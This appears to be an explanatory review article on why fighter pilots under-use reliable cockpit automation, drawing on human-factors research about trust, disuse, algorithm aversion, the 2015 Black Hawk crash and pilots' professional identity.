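# Why fighter pilots under-use reliable automation: trust, professional identity and blame

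## What it means for a pilot to under-use a reliable machine

Automation is a machine or program that does all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Military aircraft carry a great deal of it, and pilots usually have some say over whether to rely on it. Sometimes they switch an aid off, act against its advice, or argue against installing it. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) call this disuse when the aid would have given a better result than the pilot's own judgement. In almost every real case, it is hard to tell whether pilots refused an aid because of the habits and pride of their profession or because the machine was not yet good enough.

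Fighters are built mainly to destroy other aircraft, though most modern types also attack targets on the ground. The pilot is often alone in the cockpit, but some fighters, such as the F-15E Strike Eagle, have a second seat for a weapons systems officer. Barela's *Spatial Disorientation Leads to F-15E Crash, Death of Pilot* describes a night crash in March 2012 in which the disoriented pilot died and the weapons systems officer escaped with minor injuries. Fighters normally work in formation, commonly in twos and fours, with one pilot leading and the others following and protecting. So a single person flies, navigates, watches the sensors, talks on the radio and manages the weapons while keeping track of several other aircraft, usually with nobody in the next seat to take over a task or catch a mistake.

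Automation can now help with most of that work. Flight-control computers turn movements of the stick into movements of the control surfaces, and an autopilot can hold a height or a heading. Protective systems intervene to prevent crashes, as when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, briefly takes control of a fighter to stop it hitting the ground. Radar and other sensors find and track targets, and computing sights work out where to aim. Some newer programs recommend tactics. The most recent addition is the uncrewed wingman, a combat drone that flies with a crewed fighter and takes tasks from its pilot. Some of these systems are easier to refuse than others. F-16 pilots cannot do without flight-control computers, because the aircraft is aerodynamically unstable by design and needs them to stay controllable, but a pilot can ignore a tactical recommendation without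 switching anything off.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, a review of research on how people work with automated systems. By "use" they mean the voluntary switching on or off of automation by the person operating it. (Switching off is use too. A pilot who disconnects an autopilot that is holding the wrong heading has used it perfectly well.)

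Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that the operator stops monitoring it or lets its output settle questions it shouldn't. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* gives the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

Disuse, the opposite error, is the neglect or under-use of automation. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause, and they attribute many false alarms to designers who set a warning's sensitivity without considering the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a warning sounds in 99 of every 100 emergencies and in 1 of every 100 safe moments, and that one moment in 10,000 is an emergency. A million moments then contain 100 emergencies, which produce 99 correct warnings,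 and 999,900 safe moments, which produce 9,999 false ones. Although the warning detects 99% of emergencies, a pilot who hears it is in real danger only about one time in a hundred.

Abuse is an error by designers and managers. They automate a function without due regard for how people will then perform, and the operator's job becomes whatever is left over. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can lead operators into misuse and disuse. So when somebody complains of stubborn pilots, the trouble may have started with the people who specified the aid.

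### Trust is an attitude, disuse is a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly a person's confidence that the machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, but Lee and See count willingness as an intention, which comes after trust. Drawing on earlier work on attitudes and behaviour, they propose that beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

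Circumstances often keep pilots from using an aid they trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust an aid and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, and others for whom engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. Workload also matters, as does self-confidence, which is the pilot's estimate of his or her own performance without the aid. A pilot can therefore under-use a machine without under-trusting it, where under-trust means trusting the machine less than its actual capability warrants. A pilot who under-trusts a good system may also use it anyway, because regulations require it or because there is too much else to do. That pilot's flight records would show no disuse, though an interview might reveal plenty of under-trust.

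*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment which shows that disuse and distrust can be only loosely connected. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. They saw the answer of an automated "contrast detector" only after giving their own. At the end they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials, and they had to choose whether their own answers or the detector's would count. Among students who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. This is a clear case of disuse, yet in the written reasons analysed from one of the paper's experiments, only 23% of participants explained their choice by saying that they trusted the aid less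 than themselves.

People do not always report their own reasons accurately, so the 23% may be too low. It is also unclear how well students represent pilots. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who were accustomed to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. That is a reason not to start by assuming that pilots as a group dislike machines.

Lee and See plot how much a person trusts automation (vertical axis) against how capable the automation is (horizontal axis). Trust is calibrated along the diagonal, where it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and may lead to misuse. Under-trust, which they call "distrust", lies below it and may lead to disuse.

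On this chart, a pilot who places little trust in a poor system sits on the diagonal and is as well calibrated as one who places great trust in an excellent system. When engineers improve a machine, its point on the chart moves to the right. A pilot whose trust stays the same will then under-trust the machine, even if his or her doubts were sound before the improvement.

Two terms from Lee and See qualify the chart. "Resolution" is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to trust. "Specificity" is whether a person's trust attaches to a particular function and moment or just to the system as a whole. An autopilot may be excellent in steady flight and useless once the aircraft is tumbling, so a pilot with one overall level of trust in it will be wrong about at least one of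 those situations.

### When a refusal counts as disuse

Disuse in aviation takes three forms. A pilot may switch an aid off or never switch it on. A pilot may leave it running but ignore it, or override it by acting against its advice or taking back control. Or an air force may decline to buy or install the aid, so its pilots cannot choose whether to use it.

Disuse caused by false alarms tends to take the form of ignoring the aid. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a paper on air traffic control, describes how controllers might disregard alerts if false collision warnings are frequent and sound the same as other alarms, and calls this disuse. Refusing to install an aid fits the 1997 definition somewhat loosely, because commanders, engineers and budget officials are also involved, and pilots' opinions of the aid may explain only some of the result.

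A pilot's refusal to use an aid counts as disuse only if the aid would have done better in the conditions the pilot faced. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a rational decision-maker as someone who relies on an aid when doing so brings the largest gain or the smallest loss. Not relying on it in that situation is disuse, and relying on it when one's own judgement would serve better is misuse.

An imperfect aid is worth having if it errs less often than the pilot, for example one time in ten rather than one time in five. This comparison depends on the conditions, because an aid's record in clear weather over a desert is weak evidence of how it will perform in fog over water.

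"Better" has to account for the consequences of errors. Suppose a warning is right one time in a hundred. If heeding it takes a few seconds and a little fuel, while ignoring a true warning means losing the aircraft, the pilot does better to heed it every time. Ignoring it is disuse, even though a pilot who ignores it will be right 99 times out of 100. But if heeding it means turning into the path of a missile, the pilot may well do better to ignore it, even with the same detector and the same error rates.

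In another of their experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues measured disuse as P(error | aid correct), the probability that a person answers wrongly when the aid has answered rightly. That measure is sensible over a couple of hundred slides, but it would mislead anyone studying a single crash. It would count any override of an aid that happened to be right as disuse, even if the aid was very unreliable. The fair question is how the aid would generally have performed in conditions like those of the crash. Even if it would have performed well, the pilot's refusal may have been reasonable given what the pilot knew at the time.

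### The Black Hawk crash of March 2015

The test can be hard to apply outside the laboratory, because no one can fly the same flight twice. A much-discussed kind of example is an accident in which the crew had automatic help available but did not use it in time. *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2017), a set of slides by researchers at US Air Force and Army laboratories, presents one such accident, the loss of a UH-60M Black Hawk helicopter. Its other case is the long delay in fitting Auto-GCAS. According to the slides, the Black Hawk crew took off at night into fog, soon became disoriented, and set up the automatic hover but did not engage it until far too late. Seven US Marines and four Louisiana National Guardsmen died.

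This was an Army National Guard helicopter crew with two pilots, not a fighter crew. The slides also give the wrong date and place for the accident, June 2015 in the Gulf of Mexico. It happened on 10 March 2015 in Santa Rosa Sound, on Florida's Gulf coast, and the Guard announced the findings of the investigation in June.

The Louisiana National Guard's *Black Hawk crash investigation findings released* (2015) lists spatial disorientation of both pilots as the direct cause of the crash. They lost their sense of how the aircraft was tilted and moving, and then lost control of it. They became disoriented because they failed to switch effectively from flying by sight to flying by instruments as thick sea fog rolled in. The announcement does not mention the automatic hover or distrust.

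Marine Corps Times' *Black Hawk tragedy orders were ignored and 11 men died* (2015), which draws on the investigation report, gives more detail. The flight lasted less than five minutes. The helicopter climbed and dropped rapidly, went backward and spun. The pilot handed control to the co-pilot, who was also showing signs of disorientation and suggested engaging the autopilot (presumably the same attempt that the slides describe as "autohover"). The attempt failed because the helicopter was already outside the autopilot's required flight parameters. An editorial note left in the published article by mistake puts the attempt 17 seconds before impact.

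At that point there was no disuse, because the co-pilot wanted the automation and it could not have helped him. The earlier delay probably was disuse. While the helicopter was still within the autopilot's limits, automatic control would very probably have done better than two people who could not tell which way they were turning. At one stage the pilot said he was pulling back to the east when the aircraft was turning north.

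It is much less clear whether the crew under-trusted the system, and the slides offer no evidence of what they thought of it. Disoriented pilots may not realise that they need help. These two also had little experience of flying a UH-60M with night-vision goggles. The pilot had about 82 such hours out of more than 6,000 flight hours in total, and the co-pilot had 13. They may not have thought of using the automation until late, which *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists as one of the causes of disuse. Brill and colleagues reproduce Lee and See's chart with reliance in place of trust on one axis. On that version, a crew that distrusted its autopilot and a crew that thought of it too late would appear at the same point.

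The pilot's professional standing did play a part, but earlier, at takeoff. The mission briefings required a cloud ceiling of at least 1,000 feet and visibility of at least three miles, and he took off in worse weather. Investigators found that neither helicopter's crew challenged him, probably because they respected him highly and were over-confident in his judgement, Marine Corps Times reports. The soldier who put the team together had wanted somebody "aggressive at getting things done". The investigators recommended refresher courses on weather briefings, spatial disorientation and crew coordination, but none on when to engage the autopilot.

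## How a person decides whether to rely on an automated aid

Most of the evidence on how people decide whether to rely on an automated aid comes from laboratory experiments. Researchers can ask participants about a machine while they use it, which no one can do with the Black Hawk pilots and their autopilot, and can make the machine perform better or worse than the person. The participants are usually students or members of the public, and only occasionally pilots.

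### Trust weighed against self-confidence

In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray studied this decision with a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could run each of its three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and could switch whenever they liked. One subsystem failed from time to time under both manual and automatic control. At the end of each session participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in running the plant by hand.

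Lee and Moray found that people tended to use automatic control when their trust rating exceeded their self-confidence rating, and to work by hand when their self-confidence was higher. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments with the plant. In the second, a statistical model built on trust, self-confidence and each participant's personal bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much people used the controllers. The third experiment gave the same result with different faults, and showed that the personal biases matched participants' general attitudes to automation.

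Those are high figures for a study of human choices, but trust and self-confidence don't fully explain them. The personal biases also contributed. Habit probably did too, because time-series models of this type normally use earlier choices to help predict later ones, and Dzindolet and colleagues note that participants rarely changed a subsystem's setting during a session, even after a failure. Their trust was less fixed. In Lee's first experiment it shifted after faults, and the effect of a fault spread over several trials.

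A person can also take a middle course between using a machine and refusing it, by leaving it on and watching it. In Lee's fourth experiment, people checked automation more often when they did not trust it. Checking takes little effort in a juice plant, but a fighter pilot has less attention to spare, and an aid that needs constant watching may not be worth having even if it is usually right.

Dzindolet and colleagues built a general account on the same comparison. Operators judge how useful an aid is by comparing how reliable they think it is with how reliable they think doing the task by hand is. On this account, engineers could improve an aid from 70% correct to 80% without changing how much pilots use it, if the pilots think they get 85% right by themselves.

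Both perceptions can be wrong. People tend to overestimate their own performance, and they tend to expect a lot of a machine before they have used it. In one of the group's experiments with slides of camouflaged soldiers, the researchers told students that either the automated detector or a previous participant would help them on 200 slides, and warned that the helper was not perfect. On average, the students expected about 14 errors from the detector and about 46 from the person.

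### Three errors in choosing

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, sort bad choices into recognition, appraisal and action errors. In a recognition error, the operator does not realise that both automated and manual control are available. The Black Hawk pilots may have made this error. In an appraisal error, the operator knows both are available but misjudges which is better. In an action error, which the group's later work calls an intent error, the operator knows which option is more likely to succeed but picks the other one.

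A prompt or a drill might correct recognition errors, and accurate feedback should correct appraisal errors. When Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce showed students how much better the detector had done, either after each slide or after all 200, disuse fell but did not disappear. In an experiment by Moes and others, reported by Dzindolet and colleagues, 67% of students still chose to rely on themselves after learning that their aid had made half as many errors as they had. In the similar experiment with cafeteria coupons, the figure was 81%.

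Some of these students probably made intent errors, but others may have doubted the feedback or expected to improve with practice, which would be appraisal errors. The students' written reasons are some help in telling the two apart. In one experiment, about 17% of those with an automated aid explained their choice by something like a moral obligation to rely on themselves. One student felt that "anything earned should be based on how well I did or didn't do". Such reasons were more common, at 44%, among students whose helper was another person, so the feeling seems to be about earning one's own result.

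(One might ask whether this is an error at all. A student who gives up a few coupons for the satisfaction of having earned the rest may have got what he or she wanted. In a cockpit the same preference puts an aircraft at risk, and often other people.)

Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, tested directly for intent errors. They use the name "John Henry effect" for people's unwillingness to use a machine they are competing with, after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. Operators did a target detection task and learned how many errors they and an automated device had made, so they had little reason to misjudge which was better. Some then chose between relying on their own performance and relying on the device, while others chose between the device and another person, and so had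 much less personal stake in the choice. Operators who chose between themselves and the device showed more disuse and less misuse than those who chose between the device and another person.

Personal investment made people favour themselves whether or not the machine was better. This increased disuse when the machine was good, but it also reduced misuse when the machine was poor. Professional identity may well act as a lasting personal investment. If so, pilots who are proud of their unaided skill will probably be slow to accept a good aid, but also less likely to be misled by a bad one.

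Whether the person or the machine answers first probably matters too. The detector answered second in the coupon experiment but first in another experiment by the same group. When it answered first, students were wrong in 27% of the cases where the detector was wrong and in only 13% of the cases where it was right, so they erred more by following the aid than by ignoring it. Comparing two separate experiments gives only indirect evidence, as Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge. But many cockpit aids answer before the pilot has formed a view, and for those aids the 67% and 81% figures may greatly overstate how much disuse to expect.

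Dzindolet and colleagues nonetheless suspect that disuse is a bigger problem than misuse in combat. They reason that heavy penalties for failure, which could include blame, make people put more effort into doing a task themselves. They cite interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems, but such interviews can't show whether turning them off was justified. However, in the same report, they predict that higher rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse among the students in their study, so the theory leaves open whether danger increases or reduces disuse.

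### A worked example

Take an invented case in which a pilot and an aid each have to say whether a radar contact is hostile or friendly. Hostile and friendly contacts are equally common, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The aid is right 90% of the time and the pilot 80%, whichever kind of contact it is. Their errors are independent, meaning that the aid is no more likely to be wrong when the pilot is wrong. On average, 100 contacts come out like this:

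| | Pilot right | Pilot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 72 | 18 |
| Aid wrong | 8 | 2 |

The pilot and the aid disagree 26 times, and the aid is right in 18 of those cases (69%). A pilot who knew this would accept the aid's answer every time they disagreed and make 90 correct identifications.

Now suppose that the pilot has an accurate idea of the aid but believes that his or her own answers are right 95% of the time. If a is the aid's accuracy and p is the pilot's, the chance that the aid is right when the two disagree is

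a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)].

With the pilot's true accuracy of 0.80, the chance that the aid is right when the two disagree is 0.18/0.26, or 69%. With the believed accuracy of 0.95, it appears to be 0.045/0.14, or 32%, so overriding the aid seems sensible. But a pilot who overrides at every disagreement gets 80 out of 100 identifications right, 10 fewer than by following the aid, even though his or her trust in the aid was perfectly calibrated.

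The expression is greater than one half exactly when a is greater than p. So in this simple case, it is right to compare one's trust in the machine with one's confidence in oneself, as Lee and Moray's participants did. People go wrong by misjudging how reliable the machine is or how reliable they are themselves.

Overconfidence can also produce distrust. A pilot who believes their own accuracy is 95% expects to disagree with the aid 14 times in 100, but actually disagrees 26 times. If nobody reveals the right answers, the pilot will probably blame the aid for the extra disagreements. If the pilot still believes the 95% figure, 26 disagreements make sense only if the aid is right about 77% of the time. An interviewer would then find that the pilot under-trusts the aid and can cite plenty of experience in support.

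Errors are often correlated, because the same haze can obscure a target from both a camera and a pilot. Suppose that the pilot and the aid are both wrong 8 times in 100 instead of twice, with the accuracy of each unchanged. The aid alone is then right 12 times and the pilot alone is right twice. Disagreements drop to 14, and the aid is right in 86% of them, so the pilot has even more reason to defer to the aid in any particular disagreement. Overriding it every time still loses a net 10 correct identifications (12 lost and 2 gained). However, agreement becomes less reassuring. When errors are independent, about 3% of the answers that the pilot and the aid share are wrong (2 of 74), compared with about 9% when errors are correlated (8 of 86).

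Information that the aid lacks can justify an override. Suppose, in the example with independent errors, that in 6 of the 8 cases where only the pilot is right, the pilot has heard over the radio who the contact is, and the aid has no access to the radio. A pilot who overrides in those 6 cases and accepts the aid's answer in the other 20 disagreements gets 96 right out of 100, which is better than either could do alone. Those 6 overrides aren't disuse, but the pilot has to be able to pick out the cases that justify them. Overriding at random in half of the disagreements gets only 85 right.

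The same goes for a pilot who really is right 95% of the time about a particular kind of contact. For those contacts the 32% figure is correct, and the pilot should override the aid.

The right cases are harder to pick out when the aid gives an answer without its reasons. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) notes that people often see algorithms as black boxes, even when the algorithms' decisions lead to better outcomes, and that this puts people off using them. A pilot who doesn't know what went into an answer can't tell whether it already takes the radio call into account.

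### Seeing the machine make mistakes

The pilot in the example misjudged his or her own ability, but people can also misjudge the machine. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes one way this happens. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played the part of admissions officers and forecast how well real business-school students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. Some participants then saw how 15 of the model's forecasts had turned out, some saw the results of 15 of their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for forecasting ten more students would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

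The model outperformed people in all five studies. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error in the business-school task, and 90% to 97% more in a second task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This was true even of those who saw both sets of results, 83% of whom had seen the model outperform the human forecaster. Among only the participants who had seen the model do better, the effect was still clear in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. In the fourth it was too weak to rule out chance, but a larger repeat of that study found the effect again.

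People were more forgiving of themselves than of the model. In the first study, participants who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen the model's results. Participants who had seen no results rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 2.70, compared with 2.47 among those who had seen their own results, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

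The second study gives some independent support to Lee and Moray. Dietvorst and colleagues paid one group for every forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, and paid the other groups under stricter rules. The easier target raised people's confidence in their own forecasts (3.20 against 2.67) but left their confidence in the model's about the same (2.84 against 2.73). That rise in self-confidence was enough to make them choose the model less often, even though it would still have earned them more.

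Participants were also more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts rather than their own. This comparison is also between separate experiments, but it fits Beck and colleagues' findings on competition with a machine.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that *Algorithm Aversion* is not evidence that people dislike algorithms in general, although other researchers have often cited it that way. Participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human. In one of Logg and colleagues' own experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then revise their guess. The advice was always 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The experiment measured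 "weight on advice", which is 0% if a person ignores the advice and 100% if they adopt it completely. It averaged 45% for advice attributed to the algorithm and 30% for advice attributed to people. When Logg and colleagues asked active researchers to predict the outcome of a similar experiment, they wrongly predicted that participants would rely more on advice from people.

Participants' preference for algorithms weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. People discount almost all advice in favour of their own opinion, whoever gives it. Logg and colleagues therefore argue that an experiment offering only that choice can't distinguish too little trust in machines from overconfidence. The same difficulty arises when a pilot overrides an aid. One would want to know how the pilot treats equally good advice from a wingman before concluding that he or she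 distrusted the machine.

The more recent *In Praise of Computation* (2025) asked people to choose between a human decision-maker and an algorithm in a variety of settings, and they split about equally. Many shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others didn't change their preference at all.

### Experts and advice

Pilots are experts, and expertise can make people worse at taking advice. In another of their experiments, Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals, who make forecasts as part of their work, with 301 lay people. The professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice, which made them less accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject used an algorithm less and did worse.

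An expert who knows more than the adviser should discount the advice, so discounting alone does not show disuse. The professionals' discounting looks like disuse because it made them less accurate. The tasks also included guessing a weight from a photograph, where a security analyst has no obvious advantage, which suggests a general habit of favouring their own judgement. It is less clear that they were hostile to algorithms, because the evidence is only that lay people's preference for algorithmic over human advice faded among them.

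Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) found a contrary result at the US Military Academy at West Point. In their study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 236 cadets did a target identification task in a survey. They gave an answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same task. The researchers think the academy's training, which includes work with AI, may explain this, but they say they can't prove it.

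This counts against the idea that military culture by itself breeds distrust of machines, but it is weaker evidence about fighter pilots. The cadets were volunteers (236 of the 529 whom the course director emailed), the survey took about 12 minutes, and nobody's life depended on the answers. They were also students at the start of their careers, without a thousand hours of practice at target identification for an algorithm to compete with. If Beck and colleagues are right about personal investment, the results might be different in an experienced squadron.

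### Letting people adjust the output

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then looked for ways to make people more willing to use algorithms. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, they asked 288 people to forecast high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them truthfully that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the group that had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own, 32% chose the model. That share rose to 76% in a group that could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% in a group that could overrule the model completely, but in only 10 of the 20 cases.

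People did not use all the freedom they had to change the model's forecasts. Those who could move each forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by 4.7 on average. Those allowed 10 changes made about 8.5 on average, and only 39% used all 10. The groups that could make changes also forecast more accurately than the group that couldn't. This is a little surprising, because people often make an algorithm's forecasts worse when they adjust them. They did better because small adjustments do little damage to a good forecast, while people who reject the model lose all of its advantage.

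In a further study, the size of the adjustment people were allowed to make hardly affected how many chose the model. In another, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more tolerant of the model's errors and more willing to keep using it. Over the longer run, limiting the adjustments gave better results than leaving them unlimited.

One interpretation is that people want some control but don't need much. Another is that they want to be able to step in when they think the model has missed something. Dietvorst and colleagues report that people credit algorithms with consistency but think humans are better at spotting exceptions. As the radio example shows, this is sometimes a good reason to want control.

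It isn't obvious how to apply the remedy in a cockpit. A pilot can't shift "hostile" slightly towards "friendly" the way someone can adjust a percentile by five points, and has no time to edit a warning. The closest equivalent may be to let pilots choose how much of the task to automate or how sensitive to make the aid.

### Fighter pilots in the simulator

In a 1998 MIT master's thesis, *Effect of false alarm rate on pilot use and trust of automation*, Cafarelli gave US Air Force F-16 pilots that kind of choice. The pilots flew a high-fidelity simulator with a missile warning sensor that had two levels of automation, and Cafarelli varied how often it gave false alarms. As false alarms became more frequent, the pilots trusted the sensor less, preferred the lower level of automation and reacted more slowly to alerts, and more missiles hit them. But even pilots who expressed little trust preferred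 some automation to switching the sensor off. Cafarelli attributes this to the balance of benefits and drawbacks and to the difficulty and danger of the task, whereas Dzindolet and colleagues expected danger to have the opposite effect. The pilots clearly responded to the sensor's reliability, though they may not have adjusted by the right amount. The higher level of automation improved survival in the scenarios tested. If it still did so when false alarms were most frequent, the pilots who switched to the lower level were making a mistake.

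Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, ran a more modern experiment for CAE, a company that makes flight simulators. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience flew a simulated F-16 with four uncrewed wingmen, looking for enemy air-defence sites among decoys. The system combined the wingmen's sensor data into a confidence score for each possible target, and participants could check the individual sensors behind it. They flew four missions, each with five targets or decoys. The system's recommendations were all good in one mission and all bad in another. In a third, the first three were good and the last two bad, and in the fourth it was the other way round.

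Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 as they flew. Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions where the recommendations were good or started well, and 2.37 in the two where they were bad or started badly. Participants also followed the recommendations more often in the good missions. But when accuracy changed partway through a mission, trust did not change significantly. After three bad recommendations, two good ones weren't enough to restore it. If real squadrons behave like this, pilots could continue to under-trust an aid that entered service before it was ready, even after engineers have fixed it.

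The pilots in this study scored higher than the novices on a questionnaire about the general tendency to trust technology, averaging 3.96 out of 5 against 3.58. They were also about 17 years older on average, so the difference may have little to do with flying. The 14 pilots had agreed to try out a company's system for controlling drones, so they may also be fonder of new technology than colleagues who did not take part.

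## Fighter pilot identity and why an aid can threaten it

Flying is part of a fighter pilot's professional identity, meaning the skills, values and standing by which members of an occupation define themselves. This gives the pilot a personal stake in flying that lasts for a career, whereas the stake that made Beck and colleagues' participants favour themselves over a machine lasted only as long as the experiment.

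### The fighter pilot myth

Steven Fino's 2014 MIT doctoral thesis, *Flying knights or Flying scientists*, follows US Air Force pilots through three generations of fighter between 1950 and 1980. Fino, who had flown and taught on the F-15, later turned the thesis into a book, *Tiger Check* (2017). He calls the pilots' traditional self-image the "fighter pilot myth". According to Laslie and Wetzel, in *#Reviewing Tiger Check*, the myth holds that air combat is honourable fighting between honourable individuals, that the pilot's own skill decides who wins, and that the number of aircraft a pilot shoots down is a proper measure of his success.

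Fino traces the myth to the First World War and thinks it was never accurate. Most victories came from sneaking up behind an unsuspecting pilot and shooting him in the back. He told Laslie and Wetzel that pilots have generally known this but had no strong reason to correct anybody, since the myth helped give them a privileged place in the armed forces and in society. In *The Fighter Pilot with a Thousand Faces*, Michael Hankins describes the culture as partly a response to the bleakness of the trenches. For some pilots it masked the fear of flying or the pain of losing comrades, and for others it fairly reflected their personalities.

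Fino took his theme from a 1952 issue of *Life* magazine, whose editors wondered whether "aces" or "flying scientists" would fly the aircraft of the future. He came to see the fighter pilot's history as a case of people coping with "technologies that, by changing what people do, ultimately threaten who they are". Engineers intended the new fire-control systems, which aim and launch weapons, to simplify shooting and let pilots concentrate on flying. Pilots soon realised that their traditional flying skills were becoming less important to winning and surviving, while operating the new equipment was becoming more important and more complicated. Fino finds that this caused tension both inside cockpits and between them, because pilots were heavily invested in the fighter pilot myth.

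Fino thinks it ironic that the systems pilots feared would replace them came to depend on skilled pilots. Pilots remained important, but the skills that had earned them their reputations became less important.

Hankins (2018) admires *Tiger Check* but suggests that the myth has more than three elements and that Fino tends to assume pilots are antagonistic to engineers. Some pilots reject the popular image. The retired US Navy F/A-18 pilot who hosts the Fighter Pilot Podcast calls most Hollywood stereotypes of his profession "just plain wrong", including the devil-may-care risk taker. Fino also thinks the myth is false. For the use of automation, the myth's accuracy matters less than whether pilots want their colleagues to see them as the kind of pilot it describes.

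### How pilots learn it

Future pilots see the image of the fighter pilot in films and books long before they start training. *Flying Camels*, a conference paper on the origins of the F-15 and F-16, studies the Air Force's identity through its recruitment material, uniforms, architecture and curriculum. It argues that the two aircraft came to symbolise the rugged individualism that fighter pilots celebrated.

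Selection and training then reward flying skill. US Air Force instructors grade student pilots against one another, and the grades have traditionally helped decide who goes on to fighters. By the time pilots join their first squadron, they have therefore learned that flying well helps them get the assignments they want.

Squadrons add their own customs. Pilots go by call signs (Fino's is "Munch") and spend long hours planning each flight and reviewing it afterwards. During the Korean War, Captain Joseph McConnell's F-86 carried 16 red stars, one for each aircraft he had shot down. Experienced pilots told newcomers to Korea that the fighting there demanded "tigers", and being called a tiger was the highest praise a fighter pilot could get. *Reviewing Flying Camelot*, The Strategy Bridge's review of a 2021 book by Hankins, describes a secretive community, fond of displays of toughness, that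 only fighter pilots can join.

Fighter pilots are a closed community, and they decide among themselves what counts as skill. A pilot who wins with the help of an aid still needs the others to credit the win to him or her. But historians' evidence shows what the culture celebrates much better than it shows how deeply any one pilot absorbs it, and it can't isolate the effect of identity on a decision to use an aid.

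### From a prized task to a refused aid

The argument that identity causes disuse is that a group defines itself by a task, and an aid then takes that task over. Doing the task with the aid no longer shows skill, so members refuse the aid or look down on those who use it. Each step could fail, and the best experiments on them studied bakers, cyclists and anglers rather than fighter pilots.

In *Man Versus Machine* (2018), Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni first studied changing gear, a task that defines a group of enthusiasts. They asked 150 American car owners who could drive a manual how far they agreed with statements such as "I am really into driving". Two to six months later, they asked the same people what kind of gearbox their car had. Each extra point on the seven-point agreement scale raised the odds of owning a manual by about a third. The relationship held after the researchers controlled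 for driving expertise and beliefs about which gearbox works better, but it was only just statistically significant.

People who identify with an activity seem to accept some machines and resist others, depending on which task the machine takes over. The researchers offered to lend 406 people a machine for making bread, after telling half of them to imagine that they were keen and proud amateur bakers. Some read about a bread-maker that does the whole job, and others about a dough-mixer that only kneads the dough, which most people think takes less skill. On a scale from −3 (would definitely not borrow) to +3 (definitely would), those imagining themselves as bakers rated the bread-maker at 0.12, against 1.52 for everyone else. For the dough-mixer, the figures were 1.08 and 1.25, a difference small enough to be chance.

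The fishing experiment is most relevant to evidence of skill. Leung and colleagues asked 305 people to imagine a fishing trip and choose between an ordinary rod and one that sets the hook by itself. Half read that fishing was an important part of who they were, even though they were not particularly good at it. Of these, 45% chose the automatic rod, compared with 61% of the rest. Participants generally believed that the automatic rod would catch more fish, so the first group's weaker preference for it looks like an intent error.

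A wish to take credit for the catch statistically accounted for part of the gap between the groups. Expertise and the expected size of the catch did not, and enjoyment fell just short of doing so. But participants answered the questions about credit after choosing a rod, so some may have been justifying their choice. Since 45% of the serious anglers chose the automatic rod, a summary by the Rotterdam School of Management, where the researchers worked, overstates the result by describing them as rejecting it.

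If credit is what matters, describing the same machine differently should change how people feel about it. In another experiment, 402 business students read an advertisement for kitchen equipment. When the advertisement said an automatic cooker would complete the whole process "for you at the touch of a button", the students who identified most with cooking liked the cooker least. When it said the cooking was "accomplished by you with the guidance of the machine", that pattern disappeared.

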